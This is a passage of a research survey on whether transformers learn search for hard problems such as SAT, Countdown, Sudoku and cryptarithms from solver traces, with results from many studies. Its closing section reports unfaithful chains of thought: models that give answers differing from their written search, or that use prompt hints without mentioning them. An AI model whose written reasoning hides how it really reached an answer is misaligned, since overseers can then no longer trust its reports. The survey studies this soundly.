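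| Largest clique | 90.6% | 95.2% | 37.0% | 63.4% |
| Travelling salesperson | 36.6% | 39.2% | 2.4% | 3.6% |
| Largest shared part of two graphs | 53.8% | 49.6% | 2.0% | 3.6% |
| Fewest edits to turn one graph into another | 60.8% | 46.0% | 6.8% | 0.8% |

On the first three tasks, written steps helped a lot when the graphs were large, but answers alone already worked well on small graphs. For the travelling salesperson problem, the gain on large graphs was six more optimal tours out of 500, which could be due to chance. On the last task, written steps clearly hurt performance. Huang and colleagues suggest that the task may be too complex and lack good heuristics, but they did not test either explanation.

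Steps raised the average share of optimal answers on large graphs from 30% to 39% across the six NP-hard tasks and from 58% to 85% across the four polynomial-time tasks. We would expect the larger gain on the polynomial-time tasks from the learning theorems, since the steps of an efficient algorithm are easier to predict than those of a solution path. The gains on the first three tasks may come partly from listing the points still available, which makes invalid choices easier to avoid.

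The design of the traces mattered too. When GPT-4 wrote the programs that generated them, the model averaged 50.9% on the NP-hard tasks, almost the same as its 50.8% with direct answers. The best version did not outperform simple algorithms in a single attempt. On large graphs, its solutions were on average 79.1% as good as the optimum, compared with 87.9% for greedy algorithms, which take the best-looking option at every step. Choosing the best of 32 attempts raised the model's average to 88.4%.

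*Beyond A\** (Lehnert, Sukhbaatar and colleagues, 2024) had earlier compared answers with full search traces from A*, a standard algorithm for finding shortest routes. A* keeps a list of positions it could explore next and always picks the one with the lowest sum of distance travelled so far and estimated distance remaining. The traces recorded every position that A* listed or finished exploring, including those that led nowhere, and ended with the route.

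One task was to find the shortest path through a maze, which takes polynomial time. The other was Sokoban, in which a worker pushes boxes onto marked squares and one wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable. Sokoban is NP-hard in its general form. The comparison models wrote only the required answer, a list of moves.

With 45 million parameters, the answer-only model found a shortest plan for 86.8% of the Sokoban test puzzles, and the model trained on A* traces found one for 90.8%. At 175 million parameters, the figures were 90.0% and 93.2%. These gains are modest, and the test set had only 200 puzzles. When solutions of any length counted, the two larger models did about equally well, with the answer-only model solving 95.7% of the puzzles and the trace-trained model 95.2%.

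On the mazes, training on traces helped most when there were few training examples or the mazes were large. Answer-only models did nearly as well when they had enough data. The trace models' outputs were about ten times as long, but the best of these models reproduced thousands of tokens of A*'s search without a mistake on more than 90% of the test mazes.

Lehnert and colleagues next trained their smallest Sokoban model to search more efficiently than A*, the solver whose traces it had first learned from. They sampled 32 traces for each training puzzle, kept the shortest that ended in an optimal plan, and fine-tuned the model on these. After three rounds, the resulting model, which they named Searchformer, found a shortest plan for 93.7% of the test puzzles, with traces that were on average 26.8% shorter than those of A*.

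### Search traces and solution paths in Countdown

Countdown is a number game in which the player combines several numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. The general problem is NP-complete. In *Stream of Search (SoS)*, Gandhi, Lee and colleagues (2024) used Countdown to compare search traces with solution paths as training data. They trained two models with 250 million parameters on the same 500,000 four-number problems, one using only the calculations that led to the target and the other using the searches of 12 simple solvers, including wrong turns. Of these searches, 43% never found a solution.

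The model trained on searches solved 51.27% of new problems, while the model trained on solution paths solved 25.73%. This is the clearest evidence that a record of failed attempts can be more useful than a clean solution. Neither model learned from bare answers, so the result doesn't show how useful those are. The search model could also use much more computation, since it could try many combinations in one response and succeeded if any of them reached the target, while the path model had to get its first attempt right.

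The search model did slightly worse than the average of the solvers it imitated, but its task was harder because it had to do the arithmetic and keep track of the remaining numbers itself, while a program did both for the solvers. It made about two arithmetic errors per trace. Its searches did not closely match any single solver's, which suggests it learned a mixture of their methods.

A much smaller transformer, with only 3 million parameters, has since learned a harder version with six numbers, called ChainSearch (Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues, 2026, *On Reasoning Correctness Directions*). In one trace, the numbers are 3, 6, 10, 10, 50 and 75, and the target is 425. The solver first multiplies 6 by 75 to get 450, but does not reach the target from there. It writes BACK, restores the original numbers, multiplies 10 by 50 and subtracts 75.

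The traces came from a modified form of A* that used the strategies of human players to decide what to try next. When first trained on these traces alone, the model made arithmetic errors, lost track of the remaining numbers and repeated itself. Nwadike and colleagues therefore first trained it on about 6.9 million random explorations, which taught it to calculate and backtrack correctly whether or not it reached the target. After this stage, it solved 25.20% of the problems. After further training on about 800,000 solver traces, it solved 71.12% of 9,000 problems whose targets had never appeared in training.

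The first stage also used search traces, so the lower figure is not an answer-only baseline. The difference between the two figures shows the value of adding purposeful searches to random ones. The failed first attempt also suggests that a small model must master the individual steps before it can benefit from demonstrations of how to choose them.

Nwadike and colleagues also tested whether the model's internal activations indicate how well its search is going. A simple classifier using these activations predicted better than chance whether the final answer would be right, and its predictions improved as the trace went on. But pushing the activations in the direction associated with correct answers did not make the model more accurate, so the experiment leaves open whether the model uses this information to guide its search.

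### Instances larger than those in training

Pan and colleagues tested the 3-SAT models' length generalization on formulas with 4 to 20 variables, and accuracy fell sharply once the formulas had more variables than those in training. Unfamiliar variable names did not cause the drop, because the training formulas used variable numbers up to 20, even though no single formula had that many variables. The 850-token context window is also an unlikely cause, because a 20-variable formula takes up at most 352 tokens, and the longest chain the hand-built model needed at that size would still just fit.

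Pan and colleagues see the failure as consistent with their theorem, in which larger formulas need a larger transformer. But that requirement is specific to their design. Merrill and Sabharwal's construction uses the same weights for every input length, so in theory a model could search correctly at every size if its chain can be long enough, but it is difficult to train one that does.

Attention never gives irrelevant clauses a weight of exactly zero, so their combined influence can grow with the size of the formula. When Pan and colleagues made the hand-built model's attention less sharply focused, it began to make errors, and it made more of them on formulas with more variables. A trained model whose attention is just sharp enough for 15 variables might fail at 20 for the same reason. Larger formulas also take up more tokens, so the model would encounter text positions it had rarely or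 never seen in training.

Training on answers does not solve the problem either. *Faith and Fate* (Dziri, Lu and colleagues, 2023) fine-tuned GPT-3 on answers alone and on scratchpads for three tasks: multiplication, Einstein's puzzle, and choosing numbers from a list to get the largest sum without choosing any two neighbours. The last task is an easy special case of an NP-complete problem. For Einstein's puzzle, the scratchpad filled in whichever cell required the fewest clues, so it contained deductions but no failed guesses.

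Both kinds of training gave nearly perfect results on new problems of the sizes seen in training, and both failed on larger ones. The training data included puzzles with up to four houses and lists of up to five numbers. For multiplication, Dziri and colleagues continued training long after accuracy had levelled off, but no general method emerged. They concluded that the models relied largely on matching parts of a calculation to similar parts in the training data. The near-perfect scores of the answer-only models are weak evidence of reasoning, because the training sets for multiplication and the list task contained about 80% of all possible problems in the chosen range.

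Written steps do sometimes help with larger instances, as they did in the addition experiment by Nye and colleagues, but addition needs no search.

The other experiments in this section offer little further evidence. The Sudoku model worked only on 9×9 grids, and the ChainSearch model always received six numbers. Lehnert and colleagues used mazes of several sizes, but they trained each model on mazes of the same size as those in its test.

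If a model needs examples of every size it will face, trace length limits the size of the problems this method can handle. Lehnert and colleagues warn that an A* trace may grow exponentially with the length of the best plan. In Countdown, Gandhi and colleagues used only four numbers because a search with five could take 60,000 tokens, about 15 times their model's context window.

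## When do demonstrations fail to teach a search?

The solver traces in the previous section include failed branches, but most solutions that people write do not. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua give the example of proving that a² + b² = 6c² has no solution in positive whole numbers that share no common factors. Someone working on this might first compare the sizes of the numbers and get stuck, then check whether both sides are even and learn nothing useful, then look at remainders on division by 3. A square leaves a remainder of 0 or 1, and a and b cannot both be multiples of 3, so the left side is never a multiple of 3, while the right side always is. A textbook would print only this last argument, so the reader would see that dividing by 3 works, but not why anyone would try it or how to abandon an idea that fails.

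### Why imitating the successful path can fail

Demonstrations can fail because of distribution drift, a mismatch between the texts a model learns from and the texts it has to continue in use. Teacher forcing creates this mismatch. In the earlier parity example with one hard first step, it made about half the final answers wrong. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua make the example harder by combining n independent copies. Training accuracy on the final answers is still almost perfect, but in use the model gets all n right with probability about 2^−n, or about one in a million for 20 copies.

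Demonstrations can also fail because the successful path contains no search to imitate. In one example, two parallel rows of points run from left to right, and only the top row connects to the goal. At each stage, exactly one edge out of the current point is free, and it either stays in the same row or crosses to the other. A model quickly learns to follow the free edges. But the correct starting row depends on the parity of all the crossings, which takes exponentially many updates to learn. A traveller who starts in the wrong row finds out at the far end and can go back and start in the other one. The training paths never show this, so a model that imitates them fails about half the time. This is an ordinary shortest-path problem, so its difficulty doesn't come from NP-hardness.

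Tree of thoughts supplies the missing search from outside the model, but the computation it needs can grow exponentially. A breadth-first version keeps every path it cannot yet rule out, which may be very many if it detects mistakes late. If a depth-first version always goes back one step at a time and the first of 20 two-way choices was wrong, it may try about half a million combinations of the later choices before it changes the first.

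Solver traces contain failed branches, but they don't completely remove the drift, because they show how to recover from the solver's mistakes and the model may make different ones.

### The Diligent Learner

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua propose a training method, the Diligent Learner, that starts from successful paths and lets the model produce its own failures. It works backwards from the end of each known solution:

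1. The model sees a solution with only the last step missing and learns to write that step.
2. It then generates several candidates for the missing step, and a checker accepts or rejects each one. Accepted candidates become new examples of good steps. Rejected ones become examples in which the right response is to go back.
3. The trainer removes one more step from the end of the solution. The model proposes candidates for the first missing step and tries to finish from each, using what it learned in earlier rounds. Its successes and failures become new training examples.
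4. The process repeats until the model starts from the problem alone.

In step 3, the trainer limits how many failed branches the model may produce from each candidate. After a correct step, the model should be able to finish within this limit because it has already learned the remaining steps. If it cannot, the trainer treats the candidate as wrong, which stops the search from growing exponentially.

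When solving a problem, the model outputs a new step, a final answer or an instruction to return to a numbered earlier step. Returning removes the abandoned branch from the model's input, leaving only the path from the problem to that earlier step.

The method needs a reliable checker and makes two assumptions about what the model can learn:

- If a path can still lead to a solution, the model can write a suitable next step with at least some fixed probability γ.
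- When a wrong path has become long enough, the model can return to the last point from which a solution is still possible.

Suppose solutions have fewer than T steps and a small number δ sets the tolerated risk of failure. The model may try up to B = ln(T/δ)/γ next steps from each point, rounded up. If each assumption fails with probability at most γδ/(2T), the model finds a correct solution with probability at least 1 − 4δ, after at most (B − 1)(T − 1) returns. With γ = 0.2, T = 50 and δ = 0.01, the chance of success is at least 96%, with at most 2,058 returns. A model that could never go back would have to choose dozens of correct steps in a row, and would succeed less than once in a billion billion attempts. Returning too short a distance only adds some returns, but returning too far must be rare because it discards correct work.

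For satisfiability, the first assumption always holds. If a partial assignment can still be completed, a random value for the next variable keeps it completable at least half the time. The difficulty is all in the second assumption, because finding the last point from which a solution is possible means knowing which partial assignments can be completed, which is the satisfiability problem itself. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua argue that mistakes are much easier to recognise in hindsight. That is true of the two rows of points, but when a formula reaches a contradiction, it is often unclear which of many earlier guesses caused it, so DPLL goes back to its most recent guess. Unless NP-hard problems have efficient randomised algorithms, the guarantee cannot cover every formula.

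Beresnev, Makharev and colleagues (2026), in *Search, Fail, Recover*, apply the method to language models with 0.6 and 4 billion parameters. In their hidden-graph task, the model searches for a route but is shown only the connections out of its current point, so it cannot avoid wrong turns by planning ahead. The table compares fine-tuning on successful paths alone with the full method.

| Task | Successful paths only | Diligent Learner |
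|---|---|---|
| Hidden graph | 3.8% | 76.5% |
| 4×4 Sudoku, mixed difficulty | 65% | 82% |
| 4×4 Sudoku, hardest level | 48% | 66% |
| Blocksworld | 29% | 50% |

The hidden-graph result is strong evidence that models need examples of backtracking, at least when wrong turns are unavoidable. The Blocksworld gain, by contrast, probably came mostly from the additional examples that exploration produced, because backtracking helped with just over 11% of the nearly 700 problems that only the Diligent Learner solved. On Sudoku, the model did better when it kept a short note about the branch it had abandoned, since otherwise it could repeat the same mistake. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua had advised against keeping the entire failed search in context, which could cause more drift.

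### Nine puzzles and a small adapter

Patel (2026), in *A Verifiable Search Is Not a Learnable Chain-of-Thought*, reports a much less successful attempt to teach search, from a competition run by the chipmaker NVIDIA. Entrants could change the 30-billion-parameter model Nemotron-3-Nano only by adding a small adapter, which leaves the original weights alone and adds a limited correction to them. The adapter's rank, which restricts how complex that correction can be, was capped at 32. The model could write up to 7,680 tokens per puzzle.

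The competition had nine types of puzzle, each produced by its own program. Patel wrote a solver for each type, turned the solvers' steps into text and trained adapters on these traces. The test puzzles came from the same programs as the competition's training puzzles, so unfamiliar types of puzzle cannot explain the failures.

| Puzzle | Solver | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Roman numerals, unit conversion and falling objects (three types) | 100% | about 100% |
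| Substitution cipher | 100% | about 99% |
| Hidden rule for changing eight bits | 98.9% | 67.8% |
| Equations, operator seen in the examples | 95.1% | 83% |
| Equations, new operator | 20.6% | 18% |
| Cryptarithms, operator seen in the examples | 71% | 1–7% |
| Cryptarithms, new operator | 59% | 2% |

In a cryptarithm, symbols replace the digits and operators in several example equations, so 12 + 21 = 33 might appear as "ab?ba = cc". The solver has to work out which digit or operation each symbol stands for and whether the numbers run backwards. The program assigns the symbols at random, so a symbol's appearance is no clue to its digit. Patel's solver tries assignments and backtracks until it finds some that satisfy all the examples at once.

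Patel designed eleven kinds of trace for the cryptarithms with a familiar operator. Some described the backtracking, some listed the evidence for each elimination, and some numbered the attempts. Every tested design scored between 1% and 7%. The share of responses cut off by the token limit varied from 1% to 87% without affecting accuracy. When the traces described the full search, the model often kept repeating earlier attempts until it ran out of tokens.

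### Correct arithmetic and wrong conclusions

Patel audited 7,566 lines from 100 of the model's responses to see where the reasoning went wrong, scoring the arithmetic on a line separately from the verdict on whether to keep or drop a candidate. In one response, the model was looking for a product ending in 4. It correctly wrote that 6 × 4 ends in 4, then concluded on the same line that nothing matched and dropped the right operation.

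This kind of error was typical. On the lines that eliminated candidates, the arithmetic was correct 97% to 100% of the time, depending on the type of line, but the verdict followed from it only 16% to 57% of the time. In part of the study, Patel gives the upper figure as 51%. The most common type of line had perfect arithmetic but correct verdicts only 35% of the time. Half the responses had gone wrong by about their 552nd token, long before the limit.

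Patel calls this pattern "verdict-as-token" and attributes it to teacher forcing. In the training traces, the words "none matches, drop" appear only where they are true. A model can learn to predict them from the layout of the trace without learning to compare the numbers, and the difference shows only when it writes its own traces. Patel also notes that the error on the training traces fell almost to zero in every run. Memorising the traces would produce the same result, and each run used at most a few thousand of them.

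The drift was more extreme when Patel wrote traces in a style unlike the model's own. The model followed the new format with 92% to 95% fidelity when it was given the correct earlier tokens. When it wrote on its own, it never used the format, because it began with its usual opening word and continued in its old style.

### Three changes that helped

Patel next gave the model none, half or all of the key that links symbols to digits, which it would otherwise have had to search for. The puzzles stayed the same, and Patel trained a separate adapter for each version of the prompt. Accuracy was 3% without the key, 5% with half of it and 57% with all of it. With the full key, a cryptarithm is much like one of the equation puzzles, on which the model scored 83%. The model therefore cannot find the key, though it can do most of what remains when the key is given.

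The result for half the key is more surprising, because the model solved only two of 42 puzzles despite a much smaller search. Five unknown digits can be assigned in at most 120 ways, compared with 3.6 million for ten. The operations were still unknown, so there were more than 120 cases to search, but far fewer than without the key. Patel concludes that a trace is learnable only if it derives the whole answer without search. The experiment supports only the narrower conclusion that this model did not learn even the reduced search from these traces. Revealing the key would make a puzzle easier for any solver, so the resulting gain does not show that no trace could teach the search.

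On the bit puzzles, the model learned a search. Each puzzle hides a rule that combines up to three shifted or rotated copies of an eight-bit string, and seven to ten examples show its effect. The copied strings and calculations in Patel's hand-written traces were correct, but the traces stated the rule without showing how to find it, and models trained on them scored only about 5% or 6%. Patel then trained the model on its own solutions, keeping only those with correct answers. Over two rounds, accuracy rose from 52.6% to 67.8%, and the share of responses cut off by the limit fell from 18.6% to 0.2%.

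Patel's explanation is that the model's own traces contain only searches it can carry out in the space available. A person who already knows the rule tends to leave out the work of finding it. The model's traces also match its own style, which reduces drift. But self-training accounts for only part of the progress. The model scored 8% before any training, and two rounds that the training records don't label as self-training reached 52% and 53%. Accuracy fell as the search grew. The best model solved 88% of puzzles whose rule used one copy of the string, 76% with two copies and 50% with three.

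The competition's winning team used a third approach, which moved most of the search out of the trace. It listed 4,205 patterns of repeated symbols and had the model memorise which digits and operations could produce each one. For example, the equation "ab?ba = cc" has the pattern ABBACC, which fits 12 + 21 = 33 and a short list of alternatives. To solve a puzzle, the model recalls the list for each equation, starts with the shortest and tests its entries against the other equations. The team treated the bit puzzles similarly, with 5,238 memorised rules. The team scored 92% overall, compared with 85% for the median entry. Cryptarithms made up 8.6% of the test, so a team that solved everything except them would have scored about 91%.

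According to NVIDIA's account of the competition, the second- and third-place teams also separated what the model should memorise from what it should work out. The winner's traces still contain a depth-first search that backtracks when a candidate fails, and the catalogue made this search short enough to learn. Patel therefore goes too far in seeing the winning entry as proof that memorisation and checking can be taught but search cannot.

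### What the cryptarithm study leaves open

Patel tested the model on only about 93 cryptarithms with a familiar operator, but the gap between the solver's 71% and the model's 7% is much too large to be due to chance. Small differences between the trace designs mean little with so few puzzles. About 26% of these puzzles are ambiguous because their examples fit more than one answer. This ambiguity explains most of the solver's failures, but not why the model did so much worse.

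The cut-off rates understate the effect of the token limit. Before choosing an answer, the solver may collect up to 3,000 assignments that fit the examples. Even at three tokens each, listing that many would take 9,000 tokens, which exceeds the limit of 7,680 before any failed attempts are included. For some puzzles, then, no permitted trace could contain the search behind the solver's 71%. The model had to learn a shortened version, so a fair comparison would measure how many puzzles a program solves by running that version.

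Patel trained three other models, with 3 to 21 billion parameters, on the same data, and they scored 1% to 4%. Nemotron's unusual architecture is therefore unlikely to have caused the failure. But all of them used rank-32 adapters and the same traces, so the experiment did not test whether a larger adapter or better data would help.

Patel also gave the puzzles to two larger models without further training. DeepSeek-V3.1, with 671 billion parameters, solved one of 20, and the 120-billion-parameter Nemotron-Super solved none because it ran out of tokens every time. Solving one of 20 puzzles is compatible with a true success rate of more than 20%. These tests did not measure the effect of training larger models on search traces, or how current models would perform with more tokens for reasoning.

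### Why other models learned to search

The failure on cryptarithms contrasts with the successes described in the previous section, where the training was different in several ways at once.

| Study | Task | Training data | What was trained | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pan and colleagues | 3-SAT, up to 15 variables | 500,000 formulas | Whole network | over 99% |
| Giannoulis and colleagues | 9×9 Sudoku | A new puzzle every time | Whole network | 98.9% |
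| Gandhi and colleagues | Countdown, four numbers | 500,000 problems | Whole network | 51% |
| Nwadike and colleagues | Countdown, six numbers | About 7.7 million traces | Whole network | 71% |
| Patel | Cryptarithms | 719 to 3,695 traces per run | Adapter | 1–7% |

Training a whole network may teach it a new procedure more effectively than adding an adapter to a model that already has an established style. Patel's model reverted to its earlier style, whereas a network trained only on search traces has none to revert to. But Beresnev and colleagues used an adapter in their Sudoku experiments, and their model learned to return to earlier steps and solved more puzzles. Their 4×4 Sudokus are much easier than a cryptarithm, however, and none of these studies compared an adapter with full training on the same traces, so it is a conjecture that Patel's adapter was too small.

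In *Can Transformers Learn to Verify During Backtracking Search?*, Phua, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) tested how much it matters to restate the current state of the search. They trained small transformers on solver traces for satisfiable 3-SAT formulas with 50 variables. A separate program worked out the forced values, detected contradictions and wrote out the current assignment before each decision, so the model only had to choose the next guess or go back.

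Whether a search should backtrack depends only on its current state, but the ordinary transformer's choice also depended on how it had reached that state. Phua and colleagues compared 28,420 pairs of situations with the same state but different histories. The ordinary model preferred the same action in both situations in only 71% of pairs, while a version that could not attend to its earlier decisions did so in every pair.

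When Phua and colleagues removed the history at test time, the model trained without access to it solved 93.4% of the formulas, and the ordinary model solved 4.8%. With the full history left in the text, they solved 28.9% and 16.5%. The researchers attribute the first model's lower score with the full history to text that ran past the positions it had seen in training. Restating the state and blocking access to the history were both necessary. A simple rule-based program with the same outside help solved every formula, so the experiment shows how to make a transformer able to learn this kind of search, but not how to solve hard formulas.

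The same problem may have caused the cryptarithm failures, but this is uncertain. The repeated attempts fit the explanation, since the model was losing track of what it had tried. The wrong verdicts fit less well, because the numbers that contradicted them were often on the same line. Perhaps the model was reacting to a run of earlier lines that ended in "drop", as the ordinary transformer reacted to its history, but Patel did not test this. Pan and colleagues' models also searched accurately without special restrictions on attention, though they worked on smaller formulas and trained on 100 times as many traces as Phua and colleagues' models.

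Sudoku is also easier because simple local rules force most of the steps. When Patel applied similar rules to the 659 cryptarithms without guessing, they solved only one, and they usually determined no more than two of the ten or so digits. The cipher-key experiment confirms that removing the search makes these puzzles much easier to learn. But forced steps are not essential for learning to search. Models also learned to do so in Countdown, which has almost no forced steps because the player can usually combine any two numbers in several ways.

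The Countdown results suggest that too little training data is a likely cause. Nwadike and colleagues' model also did badly when trained only on solver traces. It did better after training on millions of random explorations, which gave it practice in calculating and backtracking. Patel's model could already do the arithmetic, but it was trained on at most a few thousand cryptarithm traces. A small number can be enough for a simple search, as Beresnev and colleagues showed with 300 hidden graphs, from which their model generated further examples. Nobody in these studies trained a model on hundreds of thousands of cryptarithm traces, so the effect of data volume on this task is also a conjecture. Patel's solver and a puzzle generator could produce that many. Training an adapter and, separately, a whole network on them would show whether the data or the adapter was the main limit.

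## Do the steps in a trace have to be correct?

Researchers have deliberately corrupted traces to test whether models benefit from the content of the steps or from the extra computation that writing them allows. If models learn by following the written steps, a model trained on steps for the wrong problem should do no better than one trained on answers alone. The main experiments used problems that ordinary programs solve quickly, so they are only indirect evidence about NP-hard ones.

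### Traces from the wrong maze

Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, trained transformers with about 380 million parameters to find a path through mazes on a 30×30 grid. Each of the 500,000 training examples contained a maze, a record of an A* search and a correct path. For a "swapped" version, the researchers shuffled the search records among the mazes, so each maze kept its own path but the search before it came from a different maze, with a different start and walls.

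The model trained on correct traces solved 79.9% of new mazes, and the model trained on swapped traces solved 83.3%. A model trained on paths alone solved 10.0%. A program that checked every search step found no valid traces in the swapped model's output. On another type of maze, with loops and open areas, the swapped model's lead was much larger, at 89.1% to 56.2%. It kept a clear lead when the researchers changed the random starting weights or shuffled the traces differently.

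Valmeekam and colleagues conclude that traces need to be consistent rather than correct. When they swapped only some of the traces in a smaller training set, accuracy fell at first, then recovered as the share of swapped traces approached 100%. Perhaps a model trained on a mixture cannot distinguish traces that contain information about the maze being solved from traces that don't.

Further training with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model's own attempts when they succeed, did not make the traces more reliable. On the mazes with loops, the accuracy of the model trained on correct traces rose from 56.2% to 89.1%, while the share of its correct paths that came after a valid trace fell from 81.1% to 43.4%.

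The weak point of the study is its answer-only baseline. The researchers also fine-tuned an existing language model, Qwen3-8B, on 50,000 mazes. It reached 99.7% accuracy when trained on answers alone, 100.0% with correct traces and 98.0% with swapped ones. On unfamiliar mazes with long corridors, it reached 78.2% with answers alone, 99.3% with correct traces and 76.6% with swapped ones. So swapped traces helped only the models trained from scratch, and may have done so by making it easier for training to get started.

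In the Qwen3 experiment, Valmeekam and colleagues used a rank-32 adapter, the same rank Patel used when he failed to teach cryptarithms. On familiar mazes, all the adapted model's correct paths followed valid A* traces, so an adapter of that size can learn a simple search from 50,000 examples.

### Calculations too long for one pass

In *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026), including two of the maze researchers, repeated the swap on word problems. A typical problem gives the number of manatees in each salt marsh and the number of organs in each manatee, then asks for the number of organs per marsh. All arithmetic is modulo 23, so the answer is a whole number from 0 to 22. Each sentence of the trace works out one quantity, and a program can check it against the problem.

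The researchers trained small transformers on problems with up to 15 operations and tested them on problems with up to 23. In some training sets, they scrambled the beginning of each trace by putting its tokens in random order. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Training traces | Up to 15 operations | Exactly 15 | 20 | 23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 100.0 | 98.8 | 83.3 | 58.0 |
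| First 10% of sentences scrambled | 99.9 | 98.5 | 83.9 | 60.1 |
| First 30% of sentences scrambled | 98.6 | 74.9 | 43.5 | 27.8 |
| Taken from other problems | 81.7 | 19.9 | 16.5 | 17.4 |
| None | 87.6 | 24.7 | 18.0 | 17.7 |

Here, models trained on swapped traces did slightly worse than models trained without traces. The 81.7% in the first column is high only because many of those problems are short. Both kinds of model were almost always right on problems with up to four operations, but on the longest problems they did little better than a program that always answers 0, which scores about 15%.

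Scrambling the first 10% of the sentences in each training trace did not lower accuracy, although the checker rejected every trace that the resulting model wrote. The scrambled part was at most a sentence or two, and a model can do a few operations without writing them down, so it probably worked out the beginning internally and used the readable sentences for the rest. Scrambling more of the sentences lowered accuracy on long problems.

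Puduppully and colleagues suggest that the mazes gave a different result because unfamiliar mazes have a different layout on a grid of the same size, while harder word problems need more operations in sequence. This fits the theory that a single pass through the model has a fixed depth. The form of the answer may also matter. A path is a long list of moves, so a model can work step by step as it writes, but it has to produce the answer to a word problem all at once.

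The content of the steps also matters in ordinary chains of thought. In *The Potential of CoT for Reasoning*, Bachmann, Jiang and colleagues (2026) cut chains off at various points and measured how often a model reached the right answer from there. The first 20% of a stronger model's chain could be enough for a weaker model to solve competition mathematics problems it had previously been unable to solve.

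### Dots in place of steps

*Let's Think Dot by Dot* (Pfau, Merrill and Bowman, 2024) went further and replaced the whole chain of thought with a row of dots. The main task was to decide whether a list contains three numbers whose digits add up to a multiple of 10 in each position. For example, 75, 22 and 13 qualify, because 7 + 2 + 1 and 5 + 2 + 3 both equal 10. On lists of 12 numbers, a small transformer was right 100% of the time with the dots and 66% without them, and 66% is close to guessing.

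The dots gave the model more positions at which to compute, but it had to learn how to use them. Half of its training examples contained written chains that listed the sums of pairs, and no sum depended on another. Models trained only on dots did no better than models that answered immediately. When later steps in the written chains depended on earlier ones, dots didn't help in eight of nine runs.

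Dots cannot replace every chain, because they don't carry a result from one pass to the next. Pfau and colleagues note that a transformer with polynomially many dots can solve only problems in TC0. The dots let it do more work in parallel but don't let it carry out a longer sequence of steps, so they probably can't replace a solver's trace.

Commercial models from 2023 gained nothing from filler dots, but some later models do benefit from filler. In *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, Greenblatt (2025) had models answer fairly easy competition problems without writing out any reasoning. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45% without filler and 51% when the numbers from 1 to 300 came between the problem and the answer. With up to 12,000 tokens of written reasoning, it scored 90.6%. Several other models, including GPT-4.1, showed no clear gain from the numbers.

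In *Reading Between the Dots*, Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026) looked at what happens inside a model when filler dots take the place of written steps. Filler raised DeepSeek V3's accuracy on small systems of equations from 31% to 61%. The researchers could read many of the intermediate values, which the dots don't show, from the model's internal activations at the filler positions. When they replaced those activations with ones from a different problem, the answer changed about 35% of the time. When the model wrote its reasoning out, each value appeared internally just before the model wrote it, so on this task the written steps matched the calculation.

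### Why a longer trace can teach better

A model does not always learn best from the most efficient trace, even when every step is correct. In *On the Bias of Next-Token Predictors Toward Systematically Inefficient Reasoning*, Alberghi, Demyanenko and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer with 28.5 million parameters to find the route with the lowest total weight through a network. The network's points were arranged in up to seven layers, and each connection led to the next layer and had a numerical weight. Without traces, the model failed on large networks even after training on about 340,000 examples.

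The researchers compared several ways of writing out the solution. Dynamic programming finds the shortest route to every point in one layer before it moves to the next, and took 33 steps on average. A depth-first search must revise earlier results whenever it finds a shorter route to a point, and took 58 steps.

Each model trained on 128 million tokens, so the depth-first model saw about a third fewer networks. It still found the optimal route more often, and its lead grew when both models saw the same number of networks. Trace length alone did not cause this advantage. Writing every dynamic-programming step twice raised the average to 65 steps and slightly reduced accuracy. Exploring the points in random order took 43 steps and gave the worst results of the three strategies.

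Alberghi and colleagues attribute the difference to how predictable each token is. They measured the average probability that a model assigned to the tokens it wrote, and found it highest for depth-first traces and lowest for the random order. A depth-first search usually extends the route it has just written, so its next step is easier to guess than that of dynamic programming, which keeps jumping between routes.

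This explanation is plausible, but the comparison was somewhat unfair to dynamic programming. The dynamic programming traces went through the points within each layer in random order, which meant no model could predict many of the next steps. A fixed order might remove much of this disadvantage, as might the training objective that Giannoulis and colleagues used for Sudoku, which accepts any valid next move.

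The depth-first models also seem to have used what they wrote. Many improved suddenly early in training. During that jump, the share of steps with correct costs rose from 33% to 97%, and the share that built on the best partial routes rose from 50% to 98%. Unlike the swapped maze traces, these steps became more accurate as the answers improved.

### Trace length and difficulty

Users often take a long chain of thought as a sign that a problem is hard. Palod, Stechly and colleagues (2025), in *Performative Thinking?*, tested this with a model trained on correct A* traces, measuring a maze's difficulty by the number of operations A* needs. On mazes like those in training, the model wrote longer traces for harder mazes. Valmeekam and colleagues report a rank correlation of 0.98 between trace length and difficulty on these mazes, where 1 means the two rankings match exactly. On the mazes with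 loops, the correlation was 0.02.

The model did no better on grids without walls, where a path is easy to find. It solved only five of 100, and some of its traces reached the 32,000-token limit. Palod and colleagues conclude that trace length depends on how unfamiliar a problem is, not on how much computation it requires.

That conclusion is too broad because the model solved none of the mazes with loops, so its trace lengths there reflect how it fails. When a model can solve the problems, trace length can follow difficulty quite well, as it did when Tomlinson and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 larger and larger instances. A long trace may therefore mean that the model is working through a hard problem or that it is lost, and we can't tell which from length alone.

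### Correct traces and faithful traces

A trace is correct if every step follows from the problem, and faithful if it reflects how the model produced its answer. A trace can be one without the other, because a model can write a correct derivation but take the answer from memory, or make a mistake in a step and then use the mistaken result.

Whether a reader can use a trace to check a model's reasoning depends on whether the model follows the steps to reach its answer. If it does, an error in the trace should usually lead to a wrong answer, and changing a step should change the answer. If the trace helps for some other reason, an error in it is only weak evidence that the answer is wrong, and a convincing trace is no reason to trust the answer.

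There is clear evidence that some traces are unfaithful. In about 8% of its responses, the maze model trained on correct traces wrote a valid search and then gave a different path from the one the search had found. Bachmann and colleagues found chains in which the chance of success stayed low until just before a correct answer, which suggests that the model guessed. On one set of competition problems, these made up 20% of the correct chains from a model with 1.5 billion parameters, but none of those from a newer model with 32 billion. Brauer and colleagues cite a study by Yanda Chen and others in which reasoning models used hints in the prompt but often didn't mention them, in some settings more than 80% of the time.

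In the word problems, a correct answer can come with an incorrect trace. The model trained only on correct traces gave an invalid trace for 0.5% of its correct answers at 15 operations and 31.6% at 23. About half of the invalid traces at 23 operations had errors that appeared only when the program compared the trace with the problem, so a reader who checked only the arithmetic would have missed them.

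But Puduppully and colleagues also recorded why the answers were still correct. In about 92% of the flawless-looking traces, the model either used the wrong quantity but still got the right value, or later multiplied the wrong value by zero. The answer may well have come from the numbers in the trace, so a trace of this kind can be incorrect and still faithful.

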